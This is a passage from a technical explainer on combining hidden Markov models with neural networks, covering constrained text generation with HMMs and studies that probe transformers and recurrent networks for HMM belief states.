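The emission probabilities have the same form. With 1,000 states, 10,000 possible observations and vectors of length 50, the model has 650,050 parameters, compared with about 11 million for an ordinary HMM. Chiu and Rush's model with 32,768 states used a network for the same purpose. After training, anyone can compute the tables and read them as usual, so the network doesn't make the model harder to interpret. However, an exponential is never zero, so this formula cannot completely rule out a transition such as forgetting a mastered skill.

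Sicking and colleagues also offer a faster fitting method that matches only the frequencies of neighbouring pairs of observations. These frequencies do not generally determine the states, so a model fitted this way may have the wrong states.

Deep state-space models replace the K states with a vector of continuous numbers. One network turns the current vector into a probability distribution for the next vector, and another turns the current vector into a distribution for the observations, so there is no transition matrix to inspect. In *A deep state-space analysis framework for cancer patient latent state estimation*, Okamoto, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) fitted such a model to the records of 12,695 cancer patients who had chemotherapy at Kyoto University Hospital. The state vector had eight dimensions, and the inputs were 57 items, mostly laboratory tests, with 59 per cent of the values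 missing.

The researchers then sorted the fitted vectors into three clusters to get states that a doctor could name. The records of patients who died ended mostly in one cluster, which the researchers called "dangerous". They called the cluster where most survivors' records ended "stable", and the one between them "intermediate". Low haemoglobin was common in the dangerous cluster. Low counts of lymphocytes and high counts of neutrophils, two kinds of white blood cell, were also common there among patients taking nivolumab, osimertinib or afatinib.

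The model had no information about deaths during fitting, so the separation is evidence that its vectors reflect how ill a patient is. But the model makes its predictions from the eight numbers, and the three named states are not part of it. Okamoto and colleagues obtained the transition probabilities by counting moves between clusters after training, so a doctor can learn about the patients from that table, but not how the model would calculate a forecast for one of them.

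### HMMs distilled from language models

In the hybrids above, the HMM is there so that people can read it. In a newer type, its purpose is a calculation that a language model cannot do. Suppose a sentence must contain the phrase "gets cold". To choose the next word correctly, the program needs the probability that the phrase will still appear later, and a language model could supply this only by going through every possible continuation. An HMM can add up all the continuations at once, as in the backward pass. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, used this in a system called GeLaTo, and Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, generalized it in Ctrl-G. Ctrl-G works as follows:

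1. Generate a large amount of text with the language model and fit an HMM to it. This is called distillation.
2. Write the rule as a finite automaton, a small machine that changes state with each word. For "gets cold" it has three states: nothing yet, "gets" was the last word, and the phrase has appeared.
3. Working backwards from the end, compute the probability that the rule will be met for every pair of HMM state and automaton state.
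4. At each step, multiply the language model's probability for each possible next word by the HMM's probability that the rule will be met after that word. Rescale the products and draw a word.

If the language model assigns two candidate words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the HMM estimates a 0.1 chance of satisfying the rule after the first and 0.3 after the second, the products are 0.06 and 0.12. Dividing each by their sum raises the second word's probability from 0.4 to two thirds.

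If a word would make the rule impossible to satisfy, the HMM's factor is exactly zero and the program never chooses that word. This holds even if the HMM imitates the language model poorly, though the text will be worse. With GeLaTo, sentence quality rose as the HMM fitted the language model's text better.

Ctrl-G used an HMM with 32,768 states and about two billion parameters to guide a seven-billion-parameter language model. Ctrl-G and GPT-4 were each tested on continuing stories and filling gaps in them, under rules that required given phrases, a given length, or both. Ctrl-G met every rule, while GPT-4 met 57 per cent when continuing stories and 36 per cent when filling gaps. Human raters scored GPT-4's writing higher for continuations (4.40 against 4.08 out of 5) and Ctrl-G's higher for gaps (3.67 against 3.44).

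The HMM in Ctrl-G has two billion parameters and is too large for anyone to interpret, so trust in the system depends on a proof that its output will satisfy a given rule. The proof doesn't cover anything else, such as whether an answer is correct. On 293 school mathematics problems where the language model had left out some of the given numbers, Ctrl-G made it use them all. Accuracy rose by 3.4 percentage points to 28.3 per cent, so most of the answers were still wrong.

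Models newer than GPT-4 still break such rules. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, 2026) tests 500 rules chosen to be hard for Ctrl-G, such as "the tenth word from the end must be one of these keywords". An ordinary automaton for this kind of rule doubles in size with each further position from the end. The paper's system, NFA-LM, uses a more compact automaton and estimates the HMM's probabilities by sampling. GPT-5.6 Luna gave each text that met its rule a grade from 1 to 4. All rows except the first use the small language model Gemma-4-E2B.

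| Method | Rules met | Seconds per text | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna alone | 61% | 1.9 | 2.93 |
| Gemma alone | 45% | 1.0 | 2.70 |
| XGrammar | 100% | 2.5 | 1.84 |
| Ctrl-G | 43% | 155.6 | 2.71 |
| NFA-LM | 100% | 28.5 | 2.48 |

Ctrl-G failed when it ran out of time or memory. XGrammar has no HMM and only blocks words that would make the rule impossible to satisfy, so comparing the two suggests what the HMM's probabilities contribute. One of XGrammar's texts repeated the word "end" dozens of times before meeting its rule near the length limit. The HMM steers the text towards the rule earlier, when there is still a natural way to satisfy it.

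The proven guarantee for NFA-LM is weaker than its measured accuracy. Sun and Meel prove that the distribution of its texts differs from that of exact HMM guidance by at most n × ε, where n is the length and ε the permitted error. At the maximum length of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the ε of 0.1 they used, this bound is 6.4, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1. In practice the errors were far smaller, at most 0.3 per cent in the 232 cases they could check exactly. They also point out that nothing bounds the gap between the HMM and the language model.

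That gap can be large, because an HMM retains so little of the past. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, give the example "they fired the coach after just one". Replacing "coach" with "employee" hardly changed their HMM's prediction for the next word. They therefore let the language model's internal vector set the belief state and kept the HMM for computing the probabilities of future words. This cut the perplexity of the next word by 60 per cent, and of whole continuations by 10 to 15 per cent. The limit of log₂ K bits still applies, and an auditor can no longer use Bayes' rule to trace the belief state back to the words.

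Other work handles more kinds of rules. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) uses the HMM to steer text towards qualities such as safety or a particular style, which have no simple logical definition. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) handles pushdown automata, which can check nested structures such as matching brackets. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) uses automata, optionally combined with HMMs, to guide a sampling method that reduces the distortion caused by blocking words one at a time. In *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026), the HMM guides a model's reasoning during training. The researchers deliberately let the HMM overfit the training problems because they never use it on anything else.

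### Measuring which part does the predicting

In a hybrid, the network is meant to improve the forecast and the HMM to explain it. One can test this by scoring the hybrid, the HMM alone and the network alone on the same new data. On the Linux data, with the largest LSTM and the HMM trained first, removing the HMM worsened the score by 0.01, while removing the LSTM worsened it by 0.89. Explaining that model's forecasts by its ten named states would therefore describe a part that could be removed with almost no loss of accuracy.

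A small loss does not prove that the trained hybrid ignores its HMM, because both parts may carry the same information, in which case either can replace the other after retraining. A more direct test is to keep the trained weights fixed, swap in belief states from random other places in the text, and measure how much worse the forecasts become. With a final layer like Krakovna and Doshi-Velez's, one can also split a single forecast into contributions from the HMM and the LSTM. If the HMM's terms favour a bracket over a semicolon by 1 and the LSTM's terms favour the semicolon by 3, the model ranks the semicolon higher because of the LSTM, whatever label the HMM state has. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez published neither test.

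Few of the other studies removed each part in turn. Baucum and colleagues removed the networks but not the HMM, so a regression from age, brain scan and first score to last score might have forecast just as well. Okamoto and colleagues compared their model with three simpler methods, but they judged them by plots of the patients' states instead of by forecasts, and did not include a three-state HMM. Yidou-Weng and colleagues separated the contributions of the HMM and the network when they steered GPT-2 away from toxic text. The average toxicity score was 0.254 without an HMM, 0.016 with an ordinary HMM and 0.015 with the network-assisted one, so the ordinary HMM achieved nearly all of the reduction.

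### Which guarantees survive

Sicking and colleagues recommend HMMs partly because the theory of HMMs is well developed. How much of that theory still applies to a combined model depends on which parts of the HMM the neural network replaces.

| Hybrid | Exact beliefs and probabilities of future events | Theorems about recovering the states |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM beside an HMM trained first | For the HMM, not for the combined forecast | Apply to the HMM alone |
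| HMRNN without additions | Yes | Apply as before |
| HMRNN with added networks | Yes | Need a new proof, because the training objective has changed |
| DenseHMM, fitted by likelihood | Yes | Apply if the vectors can express the true tables |
| Deep state-space model | No, only approximations | Those for K states do not apply |
| HMM distilled from a language model | For the HMM, not for the language model | Do not apply, because no HMM of that size produced the text |

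Baum–Welch guarantees that the likelihood never falls during training. The same guarantee holds for DenseHMM as long as each gradient step raises the lower bound described earlier. It doesn't hold for deep state-space models, or for factorial HMMs when they are fitted approximately.

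## Finding HMM-like states inside neural networks

Researchers who attach an HMM to a neural network usually assume that the network's own state is unreadable. Since 2024, several groups have tested this assumption by training networks on sequences from a known HMM and looking for the HMM's belief state in the networks' internal vectors. They often find it, but it is harder to show that the network uses it, and harder still to check that the belief state was read correctly when the states that produced the data are unknown.

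### Why good prediction requires the belief state

Suppose a process endlessly repeats a pattern of 0, 1 and then a random bit. Someone who starts watching at an unknown point and sees 0 then 1 knows that the random bit comes next, but someone who sees 1 then 0 can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next. In both cases, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is 0, the symbol after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

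A predictor that merged the two histories because they give the same forecast for the next symbol would therefore make wrong predictions one step later. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses this process to explain why a network trained only to predict the next symbol should still keep track of more than the next symbol's probabilities. The network can treat two histories alike only if they imply the same probabilities for the whole future. In an HMM, the belief state determines those probabilities.

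A recurrent network has to keep this information in its vector. A transformer can access earlier items directly, so the argument only suggests that the information should be somewhere in its layers.

The argument doesn't settle how a network stores the information. Infinitely many HMMs can produce the same sequences, and Shai and colleagues expect to find the belief state of the smallest one. A network could store even that belief state in a scrambled form. They cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts one HMM perfectly, although no linear map recovers the arrangement of the HMM's belief states.

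### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe estimates each probability in the belief state as a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's vector, plus a constant. To fit a probe, researchers run sequences through the trained network and record its vectors. They compute the true belief states with the forward algorithm, choose the weights and constant that give the smallest squared error, and test the probe on data they didn't use for fitting. The network imagined earlier, which stores the sum and the difference of two skills, would pass this test even though a reader learns little from its first coordinate.

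The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true beliefs that the probe accounts for. An R² of 1 means the probe predicts the beliefs perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average belief. Researchers keep the probe linear because a more flexible one could itself compute the belief state from a plain record of past symbols. Fitting the probe requires the true belief states, so researchers must already know the HMM.

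### A transformer trained on three hidden states

Shai and colleagues used an HMM with three states and the letters A, B and C. At each step, the process keeps its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then produces its state's letter with probability 0.85 and each other letter with 0.075. After the single letter A, the belief state is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If B follows, it becomes about (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

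Since the three probabilities add up to 1, we can draw each belief state as a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty. Bayes' rule for the letter A maps the whole triangle onto a smaller one inside it, towards A's corner, and the rules for B and C do the same for the other corners. A second letter maps each of these three triangles onto three smaller ones, and so on. The belief states that can occur therefore form a fractal, a pattern that contains ever smaller copies of itself.

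This gave the researchers an intricate shape to look for. They trained a four-layer transformer with vectors of 64 numbers to predict the next letter from up to ten letters, without giving it any information about the states. A linear map from its final vectors to the triangle reproduced the fractal closely. Three controls support the result:

- The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the probe's error fell as the transformer's predictions improved.
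- A probe fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80 per cent.
- When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the probe put every point near the centre of the triangle.

In this HMM, each belief state gives a different forecast for the next letter, so the probe might have found only the forecast. Shai and colleagues therefore trained another transformer on a process that generates bits in groups of three, with two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. This process has 36 possible belief states, many of which share a forecast for the next bit. Distances between the belief states explained 95 per cent of the variation in distances between the transformer's representations, while distances between the forecasts explained 31 per cent. The probe succeeded only when it received the vectors from all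 layers together, because no single layer contained the full belief state.

A probe's R² needs to be compared with the R² from an untrained network, which can also be high. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports that probes recovered the belief states of two interacting processes from an untrained transformer with an R² of at least 0.83. Training raised this to at least 0.998. The untrained network can score well because a belief state often depends mainly on the last few symbols, and even random weights preserve a lot of information about those.

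### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

The forward algorithm updates the belief one symbol at a time, whereas attention combines all earlier symbols at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how a one-layer transformer adapts the sequential update to attention. They used the same family of three-state HMMs with various settings. In one setting, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and produces that state's own letter with probability 0.6.

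Attention can add up contributions from earlier letters, but it cannot make one letter's contribution depend on the others. At best, it can start from the long-run probabilities and add a separate correction for each letter. The correction is how much that letter would change the probabilities of the present states if it were the only one seen. In this example, the correction is multiplied by 0.55, the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix, for each step back. The table compares the sum of these corrections with the exact belief state.

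| Letters seen | Sum of separate corrections | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |
| A, then B | 0.35, 0.53, 0.13 | 0.32, 0.51, 0.17 |
| A long run of A's | 0.93, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.82, 0.09, 0.09 |

Neighbouring letters partly repeat the same evidence. The sum adds a separate correction for each letter, so it counts the repeated evidence more than once and overstates certainty after a long run. Piotrowski and colleagues found that the vectors after the attention step had the arrangement this sum produces. The small feed-forward network that follows then bends the arrangement into nearly the correct fractal. The attention weights fell with distance at about the predicted rate, almost regardless of the letters in the input.

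The theory also predicted that a single attention operation would fail when the eigenvalue is negative, which happens if the process moves to each other state with a probability above one third. Having been in state A one step ago is then evidence against being there now, while having been there two steps ago is evidence for it. The corrections therefore have to alternate in sign, which a single attention operation can't do because attention weights are never negative. Transformers with only one such operation did represent the belief states incompletely and made worse predictions, and adding a second operation in parallel solved the problem.

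This is much stronger evidence than a high R², because the theory specifies the calculation as well as its result. But the evidence covers only one-layer transformers and one family of HMMs. The intermediate vectors matched the predictions best when each state's own letter had a probability between 0.2 and 0.6.

### A recurrent network that imitates states it does not have

Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, trained recurrent networks to generate sequences with the same statistics as an HMM's output, rather than to predict what comes next. Because a recurrent network is deterministic, it received new random numbers at every step. The researchers trained networks on several HMMs with two to five states and studied the networks with 150 units most closely.

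Torre and colleagues found that the network had only one resting point, to which it returned when they switched the noise off. One might have expected a separate resting point for each hidden state, with the noise occasionally pushing the network from one to another. Instead, with the noise on, the network's vector kept moving around a closed loop. It moved slowly through a few regions, each of which favoured a different output, and quickly between them.

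In the network trained on a two-state HMM, two groups of three units, which the researchers call "kick neurons", start these moves. These units stay off while the vector stays in one slow region and two larger groups, about 70 units in total, accumulate the noise. When enough noise has built up, one group of three switches on and drives the vector to the other slow region. Silencing the kick neurons kept the vector where it was, and doubling their activity made it overshoot its target. Changing the noise that reached other units did not stop the switching.

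An HMM with two states describes this network's output well, but it leaves out the noise accumulation, the loop and the trios. For HMMs whose states form a chain, increasing the number of states from two to five did not give the networks more slow regions. The networks produced the finer gradations by changing how the loop's position translates into output probabilities, so someone who fitted a five-state HMM to the output would not find five corresponding parts in the network.

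This is consistent with the results on transformers, because a network that predicts has to infer the state of an outside process, while a network that generates only has to produce the right statistics. The generating network is the closer comparison for anyone who fits an HMM to the behaviour of an animal or a language model.

### Information that is present but not used

To find out whether a network uses the information a probe reads, researchers change that information and check whether the network's predictions change accordingly. In the 2026 follow-up to their work on language models, Dai and colleagues did this with Qwen-3-1.7B, a model with 28 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. They reduced each layer's vectors to the few directions in which they vary most and fitted the probe to those. They then ran the model on one sequence and replaced part of its vector at the last position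 with the corresponding part from another sequence. If the model uses that part, its prediction should change to the one appropriate for the other sequence.

The experiment used two four-state HMMs. In one, the latest symbol nearly reveals the state. In the other, the state changes slowly and the symbols are noisy. In both cases, changing the neural network's internal vector along eight directions was enough to redirect its forecasts, which shows that a small part of the vector drives the predictions.

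With the slow, noisy HMM, however, the probe also worked well on the first three layers, but even replacing the entire vector there did not redirect the forecast. Later layers presumably used the earlier symbols to recompute what the researchers had overwritten. An auditor who used only the probe would have pointed to a part of the model that the forecast does not depend on. OLMo-2-1B, which predicted these sequences poorly, is a more extreme case. A probe recovered the belief state from it with a high R², but replacing the vector did not redirect its forecasts at all.

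Dai and colleagues also compared the belief state with the intermediate results of simpler methods. A forecast based only on the latest symbol was easy to read from the model with both HMMs. Altering it had a strong effect with the HMM whose latest symbol nearly revealed the state, but almost none with the slow, noisy HMM. Of the simpler methods' results, altering a learned combination of the last four symbols had the strongest effect overall. This is part of the evidence for their conclusion that language models approximate the belief state from a short stretch of the past.

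Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, interpret similar evidence more favourably. They gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 HMMs, and their best probes reached an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When they inserted a chosen belief state at the last ten positions, in the final third of the layers, the model's forecasts shifted to those implied by the inserted belief and were about as accurate as the unaltered model's. Inserting random beliefs did not do this.

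Their controls also show that part of the R² has other causes. For most of the HMMs they examined closely, a probe could read surprisingly accurate belief states from the model's vectors even when the letters came from a process with no memory. Accuracy was higher on real HMM sequences, and the gain was larger where the theory predicted it would be, but it was only part of the total. Balcells and colleagues add that the belief state contains the forecast for the next letter, so the forecast alone might explain the effect of their insertions. They could alter the rest of the belief state and read the change in later layers, but they did not establish whether it affects predictions further ahead.

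The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. For a typical HMM in each of Balcells and colleagues' four families, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 predicted about as well as an ideal observer who sees only the last three to five symbols, which is close to the four-symbol window in the other study. Balcells and colleagues also chose HMMs with little randomness, which language models predict well. Both sets of results are consistent with a model that keeps an approximate belief state based mainly on recent symbols.

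### Whether discrete states describe the network

An HMM also has discrete states with fixed transition probabilities. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026, revised October) tests whether a transformer's vectors can be described this way. The data came from HMMs with four states, six symbols and the same transition matrix. The symbols revealed the state clearly in some HMMs, moderately in others and hardly at all in the rest. Every transformer's forecasts came within about 0.02 nats (0.03 bits) per symbol of the best possible.

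The test sorts a transformer's vectors into four clusters, matches each cluster to a hidden state, and counts the moves between clusters to estimate a transition matrix. The table gives the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of this estimate from the true matrix. A lower value means a closer match.

| How well symbols reveal the state | Trained transformer | Untrained transformer | Random labels |
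|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.359 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.359 |
| Hardly | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.359 |

When the symbols revealed the state clearly, clusters from both the trained transformer and an untrained one recovered the transition matrix fairly well, so the structure comes mostly from the symbols. Training made a clear difference only in the middle case. In the hardest case, the clusters did no better than random labels.

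A second test replaced the transformer's vector with the centre of a chosen cluster and compared the resulting forecast with the emission distribution of the matching state. In the first case, the right centre reduced the divergence from 0.785 to 0.323, while a wrong one raised it to 0.938. In the hardest case, the divergence was 0.0223 with the right centre and 0.0228 with a wrong one, so it made almost no difference which state the centre belonged to.

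The hardest case is the most informative, because the transformer still predicts almost perfectly and the process behind the data still has four distinct states, but the network no longer shows any sign of four distinct conditions. This is reasonable, since even an ideal observer of these data can seldom be sure of the state. The observer's belief states stay well inside the space of possible beliefs instead of jumping between its corners, so they don't fall naturally into clusters.

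Even in the easiest case, the clusters did not behave exactly like the states of an HMM. Knowing the present cluster improved the prediction of the next one by 0.104 nats. Knowing the previous cluster as well added 0.011 nats, whereas it would add nothing in a true Markov chain. The paper calls a first-order Markov description of the whole computation an "unsupported interpretation". Its method also used the number of states, and their true labels to match the clusters, which would not be available with real data.

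### Text whose states nobody knows

Ordinary text has no known HMM from which to compute the true belief states. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) therefore adds a hidden state to the text. Jerpelea had a language model write 400,000 short documents while pushing the model's internal vector in one of eight directions. The direction followed a Markov chain arranged in a ring. At each step, it stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours.

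Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on these documents and probed it for the belief about the current direction, reaching an R² of 0.49 at the best layer. The probe was right about the direction 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer who knew the writing model and the chain. But a transformer trained on documents in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven reached 0.41 on the same R² test. Most of the score therefore came from recognizing the eight directions, and only about 0.08 from learning how they follow one another.

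*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) looked for belief states that nobody had planted in the language model Gemma-2-9B. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few directions from a list of 16,384. He grouped related directions and found 13 groups whose activity filled a triangle or tetrahedron. If a group represents a belief state, the position inside the shape should predict the next word better than any single direction does. This held for five of the 13 groups on at least one of two tests, and for none of three randomly assembled groups.

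Changing the position also steered the text as expected in only one of those five. Its corners seemed to stand for writing in the third, first and second person. But its steering score of 0.42 was not far above the 0.36 of a random group, and a model used as a judge could not reliably recognize text from the second-person corner. Levinson concludes that confirming such an interpretation would require datasets in which people can reliably label the underlying state, and that these do not yet exist.

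HMM-like states are harder to find in larger models. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that models trained on massive datasets are under extreme pressure to split their representations into parts, for the same reason that 30 yes-or-no facts fit into 30 numbers but need about a billion HMM states. According to Jerpelea, a transformer trained on several HMMs at once in the paper's experiments kept a separate belief for each. If large models do the same, researchers would have to find many small sets of states without knowing how many sets there are.

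A network's internal states may also not correspond to conditions that a specialist could name. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained networks on sequences that no HMM with finitely many states can produce, but that more general models with only a few dimensions can. The networks' vectors tracked the belief states of those more general models. Such vectors have a clear geometry, but their coordinates are not probabilities of a short list of nameable conditions.

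### Reading a state and calculating with it

If a researcher probed DKT's hidden vector and recovered BKT's probability of mastery with an R² of 0.9, the finding would be useful, but DKT would still be less readable than BKT. DKT's forecasts might not depend on the part of the vector that the probe reads, or they might depend on something in the tenth of the variation that the probe doesn't explain. The researcher could test this by altering the vector and seeing how the forecasts change, but the test would cover only the students and answers tried.

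BKT does not need such a test, because it calculates its forecast directly from the belief in mastery. With the parameters of the worked example, raising that belief from 0.22 to 0.5 raises the forecast from 0.35 to 0.55, for every student and every history. The probe's output is an estimate made from outside the network and is not a step in the network's own calculation.

A successful probe would not show that mastery is a good description of how students learn. BKT calculates its mastery estimate from past answers, which DKT also receives, so a probe could find that estimate in DKT even if the description is wrong.
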